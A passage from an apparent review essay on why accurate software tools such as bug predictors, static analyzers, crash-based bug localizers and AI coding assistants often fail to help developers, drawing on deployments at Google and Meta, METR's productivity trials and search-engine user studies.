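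The comparison between aids is better evidence of cause, because the researchers assigned the aids at random and each student worked under all three conditions. Students failed in 9 of 20 sessions without help and in 4 of 20 with hypotheses. At face value, these counts imply that the lack of a good hypothesis accounted for five of the nine failures, but the uncertainty is so large that the true number could be anywhere from none to nearly all nine. Novices using the Whyline also outpaced experts, which suggests that the right information can make up for a lack of experience, at least on one task.

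In 6 of the 20 sessions that ended in failure, the student had a correct hypothesis about the cause by the second stage. The students' answers and edits suggest that they knew what was wrong but not how to fix it. One student realized that the program was treating a collection as a single element but then changed an unrelated part of the code.

Whether an aid helps can also depend on the user's skill. Wang and LaToza began requiring at least seven years of programming experience after less experienced participants made no progress. They also describe a study of Timelapse, another recording debugger, in which its features distracted less skilled developers. *Experiments with Interactive Fault Localization Using Simulated and Real Users*, by Horváth, Beszédes and colleagues, presents a tool that lets a developer rule out a whole function after looking at one suspicious line. In the paper's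 example, ruling out three functions cuts the search from 12 steps to 5. A developer who doesn't know the code well enough to rule anything out gets only the ordinary ranked list.

Lack of understanding is therefore probably one cause of failure, and explanations can provide some of the missing understanding. But the evidence is strongest for tiny programs and for hints that contained much of the repair. The results of de Souza and colleagues and of the Whyline experiment show that finding the code still matters a great deal in larger programs.

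## What happened when companies deployed such tools

Developers can ignore a tool more easily at work than in an experiment, so a company that builds one into everyday work can find out whether people act on its advice at all. In the early 2010s, Google gave its developers a tool that predicted which files would cause trouble, and they did not change how they worked.

### Google's bug predictor

Bug prediction ranks files by how likely they are to contain bugs and, unlike bug localization, does so before anyone has reported a failure. Google wanted to use these predictions in code review, where a second developer checks a change before it joins the shared code. *What's the problem?* (Lewis and Ou, 2011) explains that half of Google's code changed every month and its teams kept growing, so a change's author and reviewer might both not know that a file had a long history of bugs.

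Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) point out in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* that researchers had mostly tested bug prediction algorithms by automated means, without finding out whether they helped anyone. According to Peters's (2013) review of the same title, the team first showed volunteer developers at Google the results of competing algorithms. One was FixCache, which keeps a running list of files it predicts will be buggy. The team tried a version that favored newer files and another that favored older ones. The other algorithm, named after the researcher Rahman, ranks files by how many bugs developers have fixed in them.

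Lewis and Ou liked the Rahman algorithm because it was easy to explain and did almost as well as methods that needed much more computation. A developer might disagree that a file was risky, but could not dispute the number of past fixes. Their program collected every change linked to a bug, checked in the bug tracker that it was a bug and not a feature request, dropped files that no longer existed, and flagged the 10 percent of remaining files with the most fixes. Development teams said the list looked great, except that it included files whose problems they had already fixed.

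The team therefore built a time-weighted version, in which old fixes count for less:

score = the sum, over all of a file's bug fixes, of 1 / (1 + e^(12 − 12*t*))

Here *t* is the time of the fix, scaled from 0 (the start of the project's history) to 1 (now). A fix made today adds 0.5 to the score, one at *t* = 0.9 adds 0.23, and one at *t* = 0.5 adds only 0.002. A file with 20 fixes at *t* = 0.5 would score 0.05, well below a file with a single fix at *t* = 0.9.

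Google then put a warning on flagged files in its code review system. Lewis and Ou hoped that reviewers would spend more time on these files or pass the review to someone more experienced. But when Lewis and colleagues compared developers' behavior before and after the deployment, they found no identifiable change. Such a comparison can miss a small effect, and other changes at Google in the same period could have hidden one. It also covers only behavior, so even if reviewers had spent longer on flagged files, that alone would not have shown that they caught more bugs.

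### A warning with nothing to do

Lewis and colleagues drew up three requirements for a bug predictor based on their conversations with developers. Its messages should be actionable, the reason for each warning should be obvious, and it should favor files that are causing problems now over those that caused problems in the past. Peters notes that the time-weighted version met the second and third requirements but not the first, and Lewis and colleagues blamed its failure on that. This was an inference, because they had no version with actionable messages to compare it with.

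Google later withdrew the tool. *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm* (Boyter, 2015) quotes an explanation from the person who wrote the original announcement. Some developers already knew that a flagged file was trouble and others didn't, but the warning showed neither group how to improve it. It was like a compiler warning that new code was probably buggy without identifying where. Repairing the file did not remove the warning, and because every bug fix raised a file's score, a repair made the tool more likely to flag it. Google also worried that these warnings would distract developers from others they could act on.

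According to the same account, some teams found the predictions useful as reports that helped them decide which code to restructure. This supports the explanation that the predictions didn't help other developers because they had no such decision to make. The author also suggested giving the predictions to software instead of people, for example to decide which tests to run first.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* describes two more problems with predictions about whole files. Someone has to find the right expert to inspect a risky file, which is hard when many developers have worked on it. Some files in the Mozilla project had up to 155. The prediction may also arrive long after the author of a change has forgotten its details. Google's tool largely avoided both problems by warning the person who was already reviewing a change to the file, but it still gave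 that reviewer nothing specific to look for.

*Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* (Yu, Cogo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that information about risk can help reviewers. It tested Gherald, a tool that shows how experienced a change's author is and how many earlier changes and bugs each affected file and method has had. In an experiment with 48 people, participants who had Gherald judged the risk of changes better and found more defects than those without it, though they were not significantly faster. Gherald's information is more detailed than Google's warning, but the setting may matter as much, because participants had to assess risk as one of their tasks and so had a reason to read it.

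Yu and colleagues had first considered a leading prediction model, JITLine, but it was too inaccurate for code review. Only 49 percent of the changes it flagged in one project, and 30 percent in another, had introduced defects. Inaccuracy may have given Google's developers good reason to pay little attention to a prediction, even if they had known what to do about it.

### Correct warnings that nobody acts on

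A static analyzer examines code without running it and warns of patterns that usually indicate a bug. Its warnings should be easier to act on than a label on a whole file, because each one points to a particular line and describes the problem there. Google's experience with one such tool, FindBugs, shows that this detail is not always enough to get developers to act.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed attempts to make FindBugs part of developers' routine. In 2006, Google began running FindBugs every night and listing the results on a dashboard. It found hundreds of bugs, but few developers visited the dashboard because it was outside their usual workflow. Next, a small team filed bug reports for the most important warnings. Then, in a company-wide effort in May 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954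 warnings. They filed bug reports for 1,746 of them (44 percent) but fixed only 640 (16 percent). Many of the warnings were correct but not important enough to fix.

The third attempt posted warnings as comments during code review. Google dropped it in 2011 when the company replaced its review software, partly because developers had lost confidence in the warnings. Developers could also filter the warnings, so different people saw different results for the same code.

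Google now judges its analyzers by *effective false positives*, which Sadowski and colleagues define as warnings after which developers take no positive action. These include correct warnings that developers ignore because they don't understand them, but not technically wrong warnings that lead to worthwhile changes. Google gives an example from Java, where a hash table stores values under keys. The method `contains` checks for a value, but programmers often use it when they mean to check for a key, so an analyzer flags calls to it. Even if a developer did mean to check for a value, the warning can still improve the code by prompting a switch to `containsValue`, an equivalent method with a clearer name.

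This measure covers much of what an accuracy score omits, because developers act on a correct warning only if they recognize it is correct and think the problem is worth fixing.

At Google, a warning that stops a program from compiling must produce no effective false positives, because it interrupts everyone who triggers it. For warnings shown during code review, the limit is 10 percent. Sadowski chose that number somewhat arbitrarily, but it seems to satisfy developers and matches the limit at other companies. The rate of effective false positives also depends on what counts as positive action. In the 2009 effort, 84 percent of the reviewed warnings were effective false positives if only a fix counts, and at most 56 percent were if filing a bug report also counts.

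A tool can also improve its score by reporting fewer problems. Suppose developers fix 70 of the 100 problems that an analyzer reports. If its makers suppress the 50 least certain warnings, 25 of which developers would have fixed, the share fixed rises to 45 out of 50, or 90 percent. Developers waste less time on useless warnings, but 25 real problems stay in the code.

### The same analysis, overnight and during review

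Facebook (now Meta) had a similar failure with Infer, a static analyzer it used on its mobile apps. At first Infer ran once a night on all the code for the Android app. The Infer team chose 20 to 30 issues from the results and assigned them to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team believed that fewer than 20 percent of Infer's reports were false alarms, yet developers acted on almost none of the issues.

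The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review. The share of reported issues that developers fixed rose to over 70 percent, even though the analysis and its false alarm rate were the same. When Facebook released Infer to the public, it reported a recent fix rate of around 80 percent.

Facebook's developers gave two explanations. The first is that a developer who receives a report about old code has to stop thinking about the current task and recall how that code works, whereas a developer who is discussing a change with a reviewer already has the code in mind. The second is that a report shown during review is more likely to be relevant to the person who receives it. The nightly list might assign an issue to someone who had never worked on the code, and the person who caused the issue might have left the company.

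Both explanations fit the idea that advice has to be quick to check. But the move to code review also changed which problems Infer reported. During review, it normally reported only problems that the code change had introduced, while the nightly list covered code that was already in the app. Testing or use has often already exposed the worst bugs in existing code, so the ones that remain tend to matter less. Sadowski and colleagues call this the survivor effect. In their surveys, developers considered 74 percent of the issues flagged during compilation to be real problems, compared with 21 percent of those found in code already checked in. Some of the increase in Infer's fix rate therefore probably came from reporting problems that mattered more.

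Even so, a jump from almost nothing to 70 percent is far too large to be chance, and it happened without any improvement in accuracy. But good timing isn't enough, because Google's third attempt with FindBugs also showed warnings during code review, and developers still lost confidence in them.

### A bug localizer in daily use

Deployments of bug localization tools are rarer. *The Impact Of Bug Localization Based on Crash Report Mining* (Medeiros, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) followed one for 18 months in three teams at a public institution. The teams maintained web systems totaling 3.5 million lines of code. The tool grouped crash reports with similar stack traces and suggested five files for each group. It ranked a file high if the file appeared close to the point of the crash, and appeared often in that group's traces but seldom in other groups'.

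The teams closed 86 bug-fixing tasks and changed at least one Java file in 50 of them. The tool ranked a correct file first in 90 percent of those 50 tasks and in the top five in 96 percent. But developers said the list helped in only 65.7 percent of the closed tasks for which they gave feedback.

Part of this gap exists because the accuracy figure leaves out some closed tasks. In 23 of the closed tasks, the teams could not reproduce the bug and changed no code, so there was no correct file to find. Others involved non-Java files. The tool listed a correct Java file in 48 of all 86 closed tasks, or 56 percent. Benchmarks built from past fixes also leave out reports that never led to a fix.

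Among tasks with a Java fix, Medeiros and colleagues reported that developers found the list helpful in 78.1 percent and sample stack traces helpful in 85 percent. The tool had derived its ranking from those traces, so a developer who could read them well may have learned little from the list. One developer still liked the list because it made them more certain about which code to fix.

The teams also declined to investigate some of the largest groups of crashes because they already knew the causes and a senior team was replacing the part of the system responsible. Even a perfect ranking would not have helped with these bugs. Medeiros and colleagues had no comparison group without the tool, so they could not tell whether it saved time. The same crashes continued after 16 of the 50 Java fixes, so closing a task did not always mean the bug was solved.

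### Risk warnings with a reviewer attached

Meta has since tried a tool similar to Google's bug predictor, but with clear next steps. Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues reported the results in July 2026 in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. A language model trained on past code changes estimates the chance that a new change will cause a serious failure, and the review system highlights the parts that look risky. The model is derived from CodeLlama, which is far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

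For a risky change, the new workflow automatically assigns an extra reviewer who knows the code. If the author tries to submit the change without resolving the warning, a prompt appears. The author can get the reviewer's approval, add a plan for undoing the change safely, rework the code until its risk score falls, or give a reason and submit the change anyway.

Paraspatki and colleagues tested this for five weeks on the riskiest 5 percent of changes, randomly assigning about half to the new workflow and the rest to ordinary review. Engineers complained that the additional reviewer was often not the best person, so Meta built a more accurate recommender. In 44.4 percent of past reviews, the new recommender's first choice was someone who had taken part, compared with 41.3 percent for the old one. A second randomized trial compared the two recommenders for two weeks, with the rest of the workflow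 unchanged.

| | New workflow compared with ordinary review | New recommender compared with old |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the trial | 15,794 | 5,372 |
| Share that ended below the high-risk threshold | Up 9.56% | No significant difference |
| Share abandoned by the author | Up 13.09% | No significant difference |
| Comments from all reviewers | Up 6.18% | No significant difference |
| Comments from the recommended reviewer | Not compared | Up 9.94% |
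| Time from publishing a change to submitting it | Up 0.45% | No significant difference |

The percentages are relative increases. Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than Google's before-and-after comparison. The result shows that warnings about risk can change what developers do. It can't show that giving developers an action to take caused the change, because Meta's system also judged individual changes instead of whole files and interrupted the author with a prompt.

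The results also don't show that the code became safer. The tool applies the threshold to its own risk score, so authors could clear a warning by lowering that score. Some may have made their code safer, while others may have just rewritten it in a way that scored as less risky. Changes would also be expected to get more comments when the system adds a reviewer. The rise in abandoned changes could mean that authors dropped dangerous code or that they gave up on useful work.

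In the second trial, better recommendations got the recommended people more involved but didn't visibly change the outcome. One possible reason is that authors already knew whom to ask. Paraspatki and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers often already knew the top recommended reviewers. But total reviewing time rose by 10.79 percent and the number of people commenting by 6.17 percent, so the new recommender didn't just shift work from one person to another. The second trial was also a third as large as the first, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

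### What happens to ignored advice

Acceptance rates from different deployments are hard to compare because companies use different denominators. DX's *Reducing Code Review Time at Google* describes an earlier machine-learning tool that suggested edits in response to reviewers' comments. Code authors accepted its edits for about 7.5 percent of all comments by human reviewers, including comments for which the tool suggested nothing. Infer's 70 percent is a share of the issues it reported, and the figure of just under 10 percent for Google's FlowAgent is a share of the changes that received a repair.

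Usage logs are a good record of what thousands of people do with advice when unobserved, but they can't show what would have happened if those people had acted differently. The engineers who reviewed FindBugs warnings in 2009 left 3,314 of them unfixed. Some of these may have caused failures later, and others may never have mattered. The same problem applies to accepted advice, since a human reviewer might have caught a bug that Infer reported.

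A company could trace later failures back to warnings that developers had ignored. That would reveal some serious mistakes, but not whether fixing all the other ignored warnings would have been worth the time. A better test would be to hide warnings at random and compare how often changes caused failures with and without them. Serious failures are rare, so the trial would have to be very large. If 2 percent of risky changes caused a serious failure, a company would need about 146,000 changes for an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop to 1.8 percent. That is more than nine times as many as in Meta's larger trial.

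## What users say, compared with what was measured

Usage logs record whether developers act on a tool's advice, but not what they think of it, so researchers usually give them a questionnaire. The questions often ask whether the tool made users more productive, which makes good ratings easy to mistake for evidence of a benefit. Only a few studies have collected such answers and also measured the benefit, and in several of them the answers don't match the measurements.

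### The technology acceptance model

*Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) introduced what researchers now call the technology acceptance model. The model uses two beliefs to predict whether people intend to use a system and whether they go on to use it. The first is perceived usefulness, which the reference entry *Technology Acceptance Model* describes as a person's belief that a system "would enhance his or her job performance." The second is perceived ease of use, the belief that using the system takes no effort.

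Davis tested this in two studies. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with people's current use of a system and at 0.85 with their expected future use, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. Further analysis suggested that ease of use may increase use indirectly, by making a system seem more useful. *Perceived Usefulness, Ease of Use, and Usage of Information Technology*, a replication, also concluded from its first study that usefulness is an important determinant of use.

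Davis reports that both of his measures of use came from the users themselves. A person who simply liked a system could therefore score high on everything. *Does the technology acceptance model predict actual use?* (Brereton, Kitchenham and colleagues, 2010) notes that researchers usually validate the technology acceptance model against people's intentions rather than what they later do. The model was meant to predict whether people accept a system, not whether it improves their work, and people can accept a tool that doesn't help them.

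The experiment by de Souza and colleagues with the ranking tool Jaguar used a typical questionnaire. The 26 participants rated ten statements on a seven-point scale from "totally disagree" to "totally agree".

| Statement about Jaguar | Belief it measures | Agreed, out of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| It makes me more effective at debugging | Usefulness | 15 |
| Overall, it is useful for debugging | Usefulness | 21 |
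| It doesn't take much mental effort | Ease of use | 21 |
| If I had access to it, I would intend to use it | Intention | 18 |

Participants answered related statements very consistently. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.95 for usefulness and 0.97 for ease of use. This means the statements in each group measure the same belief, but that belief could still be wrong. The statement about overall usefulness was less specific to usefulness than the others. In a factor analysis, which identifies common themes behind the answers, it was tied almost as closely to ease of use (0.61) as to usefulness (0.66). Some participants who called Jaguar useful may partly have meant that it was pleasant to work with.

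Only 12 participants found the bug they debugged with Jaguar, and at least 9 of the 14 who failed still rated it useful overall. At least 15 agreed that it increased their productivity, although it saved no significant amount of time. They were not necessarily wrong, since more of them found the bug with Jaguar than without it, and a student who got to the right method but ran out of ideas there could fairly say that the tool had helped. But anyone who read only the questionnaire might have assumed that Jaguar saved time, which the experiment did not find.

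### What practitioners asked for

Researchers can also ask people what they would want before they have tried a tool. In *Practitioners' expectations on automated fault localization*, Kochhar, Xia and colleagues (2016) asked 386 practitioners in more than 30 countries what would make them willing to adopt a fault localization tool, and compared the answers with five years of published techniques.

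Polisetty, Miranskyy and Bener (2019), in *On Usefulness of the Deep-Learning-Based Bug Localization Models to Practitioners*, summarize the answers. About 91 percent of respondents wanted the faulty code to appear in the top five suggestions or better. About 52 percent preferred a tool that names methods, and only 26 percent preferred one that names files. Nearly 90 percent would accept a tool that takes up to a minute to run. The other requirements depended on how many people a tool was supposed to satisfy:

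| Respondents satisfied | Share of bugs the tool must locate | Size of program it must handle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10,000 lines |
| 75% | 75% | 100,000 lines |
| 90% | 90% | 1,000,000 lines |

The same summary says that 91 percent insist on a rank in the top five and that about 17 percent would be satisfied with the top ten. These figures conflict, because if 91 percent insist on the top five, at most 9 percent could accept a lower rank. One of the figures probably means something slightly different from what the summary states.

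By these standards, even the best techniques published at the time would have satisfied fewer than three quarters of respondents, and many of the techniques that would have satisfied half named only classes or files. Koyuncu and colleagues' later tool put a correct file in the top five for 77 percent of bugs. That rate would be high enough for about three quarters of respondents, but only a quarter of respondents preferred to be given files.

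*Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) reports that almost all respondents said they would adopt a tool that was trustworthy, scalable and efficient. That is easy to say about a tool that doesn't exist. Google's developers thought a bug predictor's list looked good, but they did not change how they worked once they had the tool.

People may also ask for more than they need. In the experiment by Xia and colleagues, one group of professionals used lists that always ranked the fault between 6th and 10th. Most survey respondents would have rejected such a tool, yet these developers fixed bugs much faster than those without a list. The respondents' preference for lists of methods over lists of lines also has little experimental support. De Souza and colleagues found no significant difference in success or speed between students given one or the other, though the groups were so small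 that only a large difference would have been detectable. Survey answers like these are better evidence of what would persuade developers to try a tool than of what would help them once they had it.

### A benefit that users doubted

Users can also underrate a tool. In *Program Repair*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had 20 participants each repair eight real Java bugs, some with reports from one of three automated repair tools. The reports listed suspicious statements, fixes the tool had tried and any patch it had found that passed the tests.

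Participants fixed more bugs correctly with the reports, though they may not have saved any time. They liked how quickly the reports pointed them to suspicious code and possible fixes. Still, they generally lacked confidence that the tools would be usable in practice, and they complained about the reports' accuracy and format.

Participants had reason for their doubts. They spent longer on a bug when the report contained a wrong patch, and the patch often misled them anyway. The eight bugs in the experiment came from a benchmark in which the best repair tools of the time could fix fewer than 20 percent of the bugs. A participant could therefore have benefited from the reports in the experiment and still been right to expect less from them at work.

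### METR's trial of early-2025 AI tools

The best-known gap between belief and measurement comes from a randomized trial by the evaluation group METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

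Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug reports and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. After each task, the developers reported how long it had taken.

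The researchers estimated the effect with a regression:

log *T* = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log *F* + error

Here *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. Including *F* adjusts for the slightly harder tasks that ended up in the AI group by chance. Tasks with AI allowed took 34 percent longer on average before this adjustment and 19 percent longer after it.

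| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (95 percent interval: +2% to +39%) |

A task that would have taken developers 100 minutes without AI took them about 119 minutes with it, but afterward they believed it had taken about 80.

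The measured result also rests on self-reports, since the developers timed their own work. Becker and colleagues checked these times against screen recordings. For the recorded tasks, the slowdown was 25 percent according to the recordings and 24 percent according to the developers' reports. The developers were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. So they knew how long their work took, but misjudged how long the same work would have taken under the other condition, which none of them saw. Each developer completed only about 15 tasks, of very different lengths, so a difference of 19 percent would be hard to notice.

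The misjudgment may itself have contributed to the slowdown. Developers were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, and Becker and colleagues list overoptimism as one of five likely causes. The others include the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the unreliability of the AI, whose suggestions they accepted less than 44 percent of the time.

The slowdown is specific to this setting. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that those with AI features finished about 21 percent faster, though with a wide margin of error.

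### The follow-up and its missing tasks

Angels Den's *the 3x is a feeling* points out that METR has since added a notice to the 2025 study, beginning "These results are out of date". The follow-up trial began in August 2025 and used newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI (interval: 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The new developers took 4 percent less (15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero change.

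METR considers even these numbers unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from them. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One wrote that they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

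Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI cuts four of them to 15 minutes each and makes no difference to the other six, so her total time falls by 30 percent, from 10 hours to 7. If she keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure no effect.

METR therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound. This assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that assumption, because its developers were wrong about whether AI saved them time at all. But a developer who expects to save 18 hours on a task would have to be very wrong for AI to save no time on it.

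Other problems could distort the result in less predictable ways. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and couldn't say how long a task had taken. This makes self-reported task times less reliable, and they were the only kind of self-report that had held up well in the first trial.

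There was some selection in the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes not submitting tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

METR thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so neither trial's estimate applies to the tools of late 2026.

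### Three times as fast, but not three times as valuable

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). In the trial, even the favorable end of the interval for returning developers corresponds to working only 1.6 times as fast. The comparison is rough because the survey covered different people, different tasks and newer tools.

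The survey also asked how much more *value* people produced with AI, and the median answers were lower, from 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value when AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on experiments. She now spends 36 on them and 4 using AI to build dashboards that would have taken her 40 hours by hand. Without AI, this work would have taken 76 hours, so she is 1.9 times as fast. But if the dashboards are worth no more to her project than 4 hours of experiments, she produces as much value as before, and a manager who took her accurate claim about speed as a measure of output would be badly misled.

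METR examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It found the descriptions from two others hard to reconcile with what agents could do. The sample is also far from representative, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied.

### Why people might misjudge a tool

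One possible cause is that AI makes work easier without making it faster. Becker and colleagues found mixed evidence for this. One developer said that work with AI "felt like less effort", and another noticed no difference. Recordings showed that when developers could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing and doing nothing visible. Time spent this way may well feel shorter than time spent typing, but the researchers did not measure effort directly or test whether it distorted the developers' estimates.

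Expectations may also affect what users report. The developers forecast 24 percent before the trial and estimated 20 percent afterward, so months of experience seem to have barely changed their minds. In the 2026 survey, METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group. METR leans toward the explanation that they knew about the earlier gap and corrected for it, but they may also have overcorrected or had different work. Nobody has tested the effect of knowing about the gap by telling a random half of respondents about it.

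People may also overestimate the average benefit because they remember successes better than failures. One developer in the 2025 trial thought AI had saved three hours on a first attempt at Git hooks, which are scripts that run when a developer saves or shares changes. Another spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and wrote it by hand. Selective memory is a plausible explanation, but none of these studies tested it.

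None of them tested the effect of politeness toward the researchers either. De Souza and colleagues kept their questionnaire anonymous, which should have made it easier to criticize Jaguar, but they had no comparison group that signed its answers. In METR's trial, politeness can't be the main source of the optimism, because the economists and machine learning experts overestimated the benefit by more than the developers did, even though they hadn't used the tools in the trial and stood to earn more for an accurate forecast.

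### When to believe what users say

This evidence against self-reports is narrow. METR knows of only one study that compared developers' beliefs about AI with a field experiment on the same people using the same measure, which is its own trial of 16 developers. The trial shows that experienced people can be wrong about even the direction of an effect, but it can't show how often they are wrong, or by how much with other tools.

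Self-reports are most reliable when people describe something they have observed, such as how long a task took or whether they suspected a file before the tool named it. They are often the best available source on effort and satisfaction. A developer can reasonably prefer a slightly slower tool because it leaves her less tired. In the 2025 trial, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial ended, and Becker and colleagues doubt that misjudged speed alone explains this.

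Stated intentions also deserve some trust, especially when acting on them would mean giving something up. In the 2026 survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, since nobody had to pay and some people named more than their whole salary. The developers who turned down paid work in the follow-up trial because they would have had to do half of it without AI gave stronger evidence that they value the tools.

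Questions about how much faster a tool makes someone are the hardest to answer well, because they require estimating how long the work would have taken without it. METR suggests defining the quantity carefully and asking managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work, though it has not yet tested whether managers' answers are more accurate. Experiments can still depend on asking participants the right questions. METR learned how many developers were holding tasks back from its follow-up trial by surveying them, and could not have learned this from the recorded times for the remaining tasks.

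## Trials of accurate tools in search and medicine

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from software development, but experiments with search engines and medical tools suggest that the gap between accuracy and benefit also occurs outside programming. Search researchers found the gap about a decade before Parnin and Orso gave students a ranked list of statements, and later search studies found conditions under which it shrinks or disappears. Some medical trials recorded both the tool's advice and the user's final answer, so readers can see where correct advice did not lead to a correct answer.

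### Better search engines, similar results

Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, asked whether a search engine with a better benchmark score helps people find more. Their benchmark measure was *average precision*, which takes the share of documents that are relevant down to the rank of each relevant document, then averages these shares. Any relevant document the engine misses counts as zero. If two documents are relevant to a query, an engine that ranks them 1st and 2nd scores 1, and one that ranks them 1st and 10th scores (1/1 + 2/10) / 2 = 0.6.

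The researchers started with a search engine that weighted words by a standard formula. On 14 old queries, a newer formula raised average precision by 81 percent, from 0.21 to 0.39. Twelve librarians and 12 graduate students then searched newspaper articles with both engines, which looked identical. They had 20 minutes per query to find as many different answers as they could, such as countries that import Cuban sugar.

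People found 39 percent of the answers with the newer engine and 33 percent with the older one. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.23), and all of it came from a query about Cuban sugar. On a query about falling birth rates, the newer engine's average precision was four times the older one's, but people did no better with it.

This result does not prove that benchmark gains fail to reach users, although it is often cited that way. When Hersh and colleagues scored both engines on the six queries that people had actually searched, the newer engine was only 18 percent better, and the users' results were also 18 percent better. With 24 people and six queries, the experiment was too small to show whether users gained nothing or as much as the benchmark implied.

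Both engines gave the searchers enough relevant documents. Those who opened more documents found more answers, so reading time may have limited the searchers more than ranking did. People who knew more about a topic found fewer answers, perhaps because they searched less thoroughly.

In a 2001 follow-up study, Turpin and Hersh had 24 people answer factual questions using two search engines. *The Good and the Bad System*, by Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, reports that the engines had average precision of 0.27 and 0.35, and that people answered about the same number of questions with each.

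### Finding one document or many

Small differences between search engines are hard to detect, so Turpin and Scholer (2006), in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, built artificial lists of results whose average precision ranged from 55 to 95 percent. Thirty people used the lists to search for documents on 50 topics. The quality of a list was not significantly related to how quickly they found one relevant document. When they had five minutes to find as many as possible, better lists helped slightly.

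One explanation is that average precision is the wrong measure for the first task. In the example above, the two engines score 1 and 0.6, but someone who needs only one document finds it at the top of either list. The worse lists also gave these searchers the correct answer, so better lists could help them only a little.

Turpin and Scholer tested this explanation themselves. For *Metric and Relevance Mismatch in Retrieval Evaluation*, they made lists of ten web pages in which only the first page's relevance varied. The second page was always marginally relevant and the sixth highly relevant. They asked students to imagine that their boss urgently needed information, and timed how long the students took to save one useful page.

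| First page in the list | Median time to save a page | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Not relevant | 90 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Marginally relevant | 81 seconds | 113 seconds |
| Highly relevant | 70 seconds | 98 seconds |

A highly relevant first page saved about 20 seconds compared with an irrelevant one, and the effect of the first page was highly significant. So a correct first suggestion can help, a possibility that Parnin and Orso's experiment could not test. A marginally relevant page was hardly better than an irrelevant one, though benchmarks usually count it as correct.

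The benefit also depended on how well people told good pages from bad. Of the 37 students in the analysis, 19 accepted irrelevant pages more than half the time. A better first page cut their time by only about 3 seconds, compared with about 15 for the more selective students. The less selective students finished quickly with any list because they saved whatever they opened, so their speed is a poor measure of the quality of what they found.

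### Studies that found a link

Allan, Carterette and Lewis (2005), in *When Will Information Retrieval Be “Good Enough”?*, had already found that ranking quality matters when the differences are large enough. They hired 33 people to find every part of an answer, such as all the US states and territories that hold caucuses instead of primaries. The researchers took real search results and corrected randomly chosen errors until each list reached a target accuracy between 50 and 98 percent. Accuracy here is the average share of irrelevant text that ranks below a piece of relevant text.

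Between the worst and best lists, average time fell from about 58 minutes to 40, and the share of the answer that people found rose from 38 to 56 percent. But people found answers at about the same rate per minute between 60 and 90 percent accuracy, and most of the gain came below and above that range. The search engine that Allan and colleagues started from averaged 62 percent, so its users could easily have failed to notice an ordinary improvement. The exact relationship between accuracy and speed is uncertain because the lists at different accuracy levels covered partly different topics.

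Even with nearly perfect ranked lists, people stopped after finding little more than half of the answer. A better ranking can't fix this, because they thought they had finished when the missing parts were on their screens or one click away.

Al-Maskari and colleagues argued that earlier studies had used too few topics to detect a benefit. They gave 56 students 56 topics, allowing each student seven minutes per topic. For each topic, they compared the best-performing of three search engines with the worst, so the good and bad engines varied by topic.

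| | Bad engine | Good engine |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Relevant documents saved | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Minutes to save the first one | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Queries entered | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

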